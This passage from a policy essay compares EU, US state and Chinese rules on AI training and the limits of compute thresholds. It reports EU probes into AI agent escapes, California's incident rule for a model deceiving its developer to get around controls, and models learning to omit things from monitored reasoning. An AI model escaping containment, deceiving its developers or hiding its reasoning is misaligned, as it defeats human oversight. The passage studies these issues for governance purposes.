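Her second reason matters more for regulation. She expects that an explanation, where one is possible, would rarely help anyone judge whether a system is unfair or unsafe. A system's behavior depends on choices about its data, training, goals and design, so she thinks regulators should ask about those choices. When the health-care software turned down a patient, the explanation might have been that her medical bills were low, which would have been true and sounded reasonable. The patient would have learned much more from being told that the software predicted cost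 instead of illness.

The main obstacle to disclosure is commercial. Tschider explains that firms often protect AI as a trade secret because other intellectual property protection is hard to obtain, and a trade secret loses its protection once it becomes public. Firms also keep their training methods and datasets secret, even though people could understand them. In a typical case, Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe the test of IMVARIA's Fibresolve in detail but say that the full training procedure is proprietary.

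Tschider proposes a system of "deposit and disclosure", modelled partly on patents. Patent applicants must describe their inventions and receive legal protection in return. Under her system, AI firms would register details of their training, processes and systems so that outsiders could review them for discrimination and danger. She wants to preserve enough protection to give firms a reason to take part.

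Tschider's proposal is less demanding than the expert intervention in training that Coglianese and Crum describe, because a firm could train its model however it liked as long as it disclosed how. But a dangerous training method could remain legal even after a firm disclosed it.

Disclosure would not have been enough in the health-care case either. A register entry that listed annual cost as the software's target would have helped only someone who already suspected that cost understated some patients' needs. To confirm this, they would have had to compare the software's scores with patients' actual health. Tschider therefore combines disclosure with tests of the system's outputs. Outsiders could run these tests without knowing how the model produced the outputs.

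## What do AI laws ask about training, and what escapes them?

The main AI laws in the European Union, the United States and China mostly require developers to describe how they trained a model, much as Tschider proposed. A few provisions restrict the training data. None of the laws covered here forbids a particular reward, training algorithm or task length, and none requires developers to use a model's internals to show that it is safe. Several of the strictest duties apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, although a model can become more capable without more training compute.

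### Europe's file on training

Since August 2025, companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. The documentation reveals most about training. Annex XI of the AI Act lists what it must contain, including:

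- the training methods and main design choices, with the reasons for them
- what the developer designed the model to optimise
- where the data came from and how the developer selected and cleaned them
- the compute and time that training took

This file would cover much of the training record for the coding agent in Zhang and colleagues' study, including that hidden tests determined the reward. But the annex doesn't mention episode length or whether graders can see the model's reasoning. An official would learn these things only if the developer considered them main design choices or the official asked.

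The file is not public. Developers give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Developers of free and open-source models don't have to keep one unless their model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, though the developer can contest this. Developers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation among the risks these developers must address.

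Companies can meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. A company that signs its safety chapter writes a plan for managing risks and sends the AI Office a report on each model, including an outline of how it trained the model. The code lists filtering the training data as one possible safeguard but leaves the choice to the company. The code is management-based regulation in Coglianese's sense, with an added disclosure duty.

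### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies, dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties.

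One set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Mondaq reports that the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. By then, the duty to publish a summary had applied for a year. Requiring a short public description is about the least demanding training rule possible, so the missing summaries are a poor sign for stricter rules.

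The Commission then turned to the escapes of AI agents. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the news site Heise, reported that the Commission was building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself. On 6 November, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened and which were in Europe. She told journalists that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also quotes her as saying that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

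According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. An answer would probably have to discuss training, because rewarding a model based on its written reasoning can teach it to leave things out of that reasoning.

In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It had not announced a fine or ordered any company to change how it trains a model.

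### Does the Act apply during training?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. This exemption matters for training rules because training is development. OpenAI's September incident, for example, happened during a training run.

Four members of the European Parliament, including the Act's lead negotiator Brando Benifei, argue that the current rules don't apply to research, testing or development and leave Europeans unprotected. The Commission rejects this. Its spokesman said the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). Bloomberg's sources suggest officials might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

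Even on the Commission's reading, enforcement would begin only after a training run had gone wrong and had effects outside the company. Cohen and colleagues want their ban to apply before the run starts. If the Commission is right, the Act still gives developers a reason to contain their training runs, without giving officials a say in what those runs reward.

Staffing is another constraint. The AI Office has about 125 employees for all its work, which Benifei considers nowhere near enough. The EU also waited months for access to test Anthropic's Mythos because of US export control orders. In November, a group of organisations and researchers warned in an open letter, summarised by Uuk, that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They urged the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. Checking a claim about a reward would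 require access to code and checkpoints, which outside auditors mostly still lack.

### American state laws

California governs training through two laws that took effect on 1 January 2026. Senate Bill 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Large developers of such models must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new model, and notify the state of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. This rule concerns behaviour, and to apply it the state would have to tell deception from habit, which Smith and colleagues describe as difficult.

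The other law, Assembly Bill 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a description of their training data. The description must cover the sources, the number and type of data points, any copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

Neither law requires a developer to disclose what it rewarded during training. For a public product built like Zhang and colleagues' coding agent, the data description would mention repair tasks from GitHub, but it could leave out the hidden tests that determined the reward. Senate Bill 53 would not apply, because the training used far too little compute. These disclosures would therefore reveal little about whether a developer was training a long-term planning agent.

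New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that made it similar to Senate Bill 53. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours.

The states have differed over outside audits. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor had requested, noted that legislators in Illinois and New York were considering bills that included annual third-party audits of frontier developers. California's Senate Bill 53 lets developers decide whether to use outside assessors, but they must describe how far they rely on them. An audit of a developer's published safety framework would also differ from the audits of training that Choi and colleagues and Shavit propose, because an auditor could confirm that the developer had followed the framework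 without repeating any of the training.

### China's limits on data

China has the most direct rules on what goes into a model. Since 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion have had to file details with the authorities within ten working days of launching the service. The filing includes the type of algorithm and the company's own security assessment. Rules from August 2023 extended this duty to public generative AI services and required their providers to train on lawfully obtained data. Officials can also ask a provider to explain the source, scale and type of its training data, its labelling rules and how the algorithm works.

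In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee added numerical tests. A developer should reject a data source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. It should also check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 96% of them should pass.

This is a performance rule for training data, and it shows that a government can write one. But much depends on how the government defines harm, which here includes inciting people to overthrow the state. The pass threshold would also give little protection against some of the faults that experiments have found, even if inspectors looked for them. A sample of 4,000 can contain up to 160 bad items and still pass. Cheating examples corrupted Khalifa and colleagues' models at a share of 1%, which would be about 40 items in that sample.

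### Disclosing, avoiding and inspecting

| Law | Applies from | Duties about training | Duties about behaviour and risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025; fines since August 2026 | Document methods, aims, data and compute; publish a data summary | With systemic risk: test, reduce risks and report serious incidents |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | Meet quality standards for data | Meet standards for accuracy and robustness |
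| California, Senate Bill 53 | January 2026 | Count compute to see whether the law applies | Publish a risk framework; report critical incidents |
| California, Assembly Bill 2013 | January 2026 | Publish a description of the data | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Count compute to see whether the law applies | Publish a risk framework; report incidents within 72 hours |
| China, generative AI rules | August 2023 | Use lawful data; explain data and algorithms on request | Security assessment for services that could influence public opinion |

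Most of the training duties in the table require a developer to record or disclose something. The rules that would make a developer change how it trains a model are about data. One is Europe's standard for the data used to build high-risk systems, such as software for recruitment or credit. A package of amendments in July 2026 postponed that standard to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices.

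The EU has also banned some AI practices outright. One of these bans comes close to a training rule because it prohibits untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. A newer ban, in force since 2 December 2026, covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), this ban depends on what a system generates. A developer could comply by filtering its training data, training the model to refuse or blocking the images afterwards. The legislature didn't have to know which method works best, and an official can check the result by trying to produce a banned image.

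The AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself if the developer's documents are insufficient, and request access to the source code to do so. An examiner could use interpretability tools in such an evaluation, but no provision requires developers to submit an analysis of their models' internals or sets a standard that the internals must meet.

### Why laws count compute

Legislatures rely on training compute largely because developers know it early. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate it before a run starts, while test results come only after development and user numbers only after release. A duty about training data is hard to impose on a company that learns only after release that the duty applied. Methods for measuring compute are also fairly well established, and data centre operators may be able to confirm the amount used.

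Their report nevertheless advises against using compute alone, for five reasons:

- Models for text, images and other media need very different amounts of it.
- Better algorithms quickly make a fixed threshold out of date.
- Compute takes no account of how a developer distributes a model or how people use it, so it predicts risk poorly.
- Developers are shifting computation from training to use.
- Distillation and synthetic data make it hard to decide which computation counts.

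They conclude that a compute threshold works best as a first filter that takes little effort to apply and picks out models that may deserve closer examination. When they invited comments on a draft, some respondents defended such thresholds as necessary and others wanted the draft to dismiss them more strongly, but everyone who commented on the thresholds acknowledged that they have significant flaws.

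Bommasani and colleagues prefer a threshold that matches the purpose of the law. A law meant to prevent misuse of a dangerous ability could cover models that show that ability in tests, while a law meant to prevent large-scale disruption could cover models with many users. They accept that both measures are hard to apply, because there is no agreement on which risk tests are trustworthy and the developer of an open model may not know how many people use it. They also warn against letting companies decide alone whether a law covers them, which seems to have led to widespread non-compliance with an earlier AI rule in New York.

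### Capability that the count misses

Developers could get around a threshold by hiding computation across Rahman's scattered sites, but they can also stay below one openly. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites four techniques identified by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, enlarging a trained model, and using more computation when the model answers.

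Inference compute is the computation done when a model is used. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a programming problem in one attempt, and a program can recognise a correct solution. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 60 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. Inference takes roughly two operations per weight for each token, so 60 attempts of 128,000 tokens each would take the nine-billion-weight coding agent about 1.4 × 10^17 operations. Doing this for a million problems would take about 1.4 × 10^23 operations, none of which would count as training.

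Ansari suggests that an ability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that makes repeated attempts or reasons at greater length. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and the reduction must depend on the task. Repeated attempts help only if the model sometimes solves the problem and someone can tell which attempt is right. Training still limits how much inference compute can help.

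Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code experiment showed that fine-tuning can change a model's behavior with very little compute. Senate Bill 53 counts later fine-tuning toward a model's total compute, but it treats a company as a frontier developer only if the company itself has used, or intends to use, enough compute. The law would therefore not normally cover a firm that takes someone else's frontier model and trains it for a few hours on a harmful reward.

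In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a more capable model, the teacher. The student benefits from the teacher's training without repeating it. Suppose a teacher with a trillion weights generates 10 billion tokens of worked answers, and a developer uses them to train a student with nine billion weights. By the usual estimates, generating the answers takes 2 × 10^22 operations and training the student takes 5.4 × 10^20. One of the AI Act's recitals, which explain how to read the law, counts the generation of synthetic data toward a model's total computation. The total for this stage would still be about one five-hundredth of the 10^25 operations that trigger the Act's presumption, and the recital does not mention the computation used to train the teacher.

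Distillation is also a problem for disclosure, because subliminal learning can pass a teacher model's traits to its student. California's data law requires developers to state whether they used synthetic data, but not which model generated it.

People can also make a model more capable by adding tools, memory and a program that repeatedly prompts it to continue a task. Ansari argues that the capability then lies in this surrounding software as much as in the model. A search tool, for example, can undo the data filtering in O'Brien and colleagues' models, and the person who adds it may never have met the model's developer.

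All four gaps weaken a rule based on the amount of compute, but a rule against using a certain reward could still cover fine-tuning, because it could apply to anyone who trains a model, however briefly. It could also affect some uses of inference compute, since developers use RL to teach models to reason at length. But it would not apply to a user who connects a lawful model to new tools. Osogami's limits on how long an agent may act alone are aimed at that situation.

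### Rules for people who modify models

One response is to give new duties to whoever modifies a model. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Its duties then cover the modification.

This limit covers major retraining but misses most fine-tuning. If the coding agent's starting model took 10^24 operations to train, the limit would be about 3.3 × 10^23. At the rough rate used earlier, the agent's longest training run took 1.4 × 10^21 operations, about 1/240 of the limit. A lower limit would cover the harmful cases along with thousands of harmless ones, because companies constantly fine-tune models on their own documents. A rule could instead depend on what the modification does, for example by covering anyone who removes a safeguard or adds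 long-horizon RL.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million. That rule took indirect account of the teacher's capability and would have covered students far below the 10^26 threshold, but the student in the example above would probably have cost too little to qualify.

### Testing again and revising the threshold

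Regulators can also require developers to reassess a model when something changes. Companies that sign the safety chapter of Europe's Code of Practice agree to run lighter tests at chosen points, which they can define by training compute, inference compute or the tools a model can use. Reassessment accounts for inference compute and tools better than a threshold does, as long as the developer hosts the model and can see how people use it. The developer of a downloadable model can test it with more computation and common tools before release, but can't monitor what each user adds later.

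Thresholds can change too. The Commission may amend the 10^25 figure, and it may designate a model below that figure on other grounds, such as test results or having at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to such models. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

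Before revising a threshold, a regulator has to decide what it is for. A threshold meant to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability should fall as algorithms improve. At the threefold annual improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a threshold of 10^25 operations would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^24 after two years. But if the aim is to supervise only the most advanced developers, the threshold should rise as their training runs grow, so one threshold can't serve both aims. Bommasani and colleagues want regulators to be able to replace the measure itself as well as the number.

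### Governing a model while it runs

A more thorough reply is to regulate inference directly. Ansari rates 20 methods for monitoring a running model, verifying what it is doing or enforcing limits on it. Fifteen already have a commercial basis at a major provider, which shows that the technology exists but not that a regulator could rely on it. Ansari assigned the ratings alone, and a second person who checked seven of them agreed exactly on five.

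Cloud companies could do much of the enforcement. Other researchers cited in the paper propose that these companies verify their customers' identities and keep records, as banks do to prevent money laundering. This would be harder for inference, the running of finished models, than for training. A few large customers book long training runs, while software sends enormous numbers of short requests to finished models. Monitoring those requests would also intrude more on users' privacy.

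The methods work best when the company running the model cooperates. Ansari rates none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning can also remove the controls built into a model, though controls on the platform around it may survive.

Compression weakens this approach further. A model with nine billion weights takes up 18 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but only 4.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. At that size it can run on many ordinary laptops, where no cloud company sees the requests. Once people can download such a model, rules on how its developer trained it are among the few that can still influence what it does.
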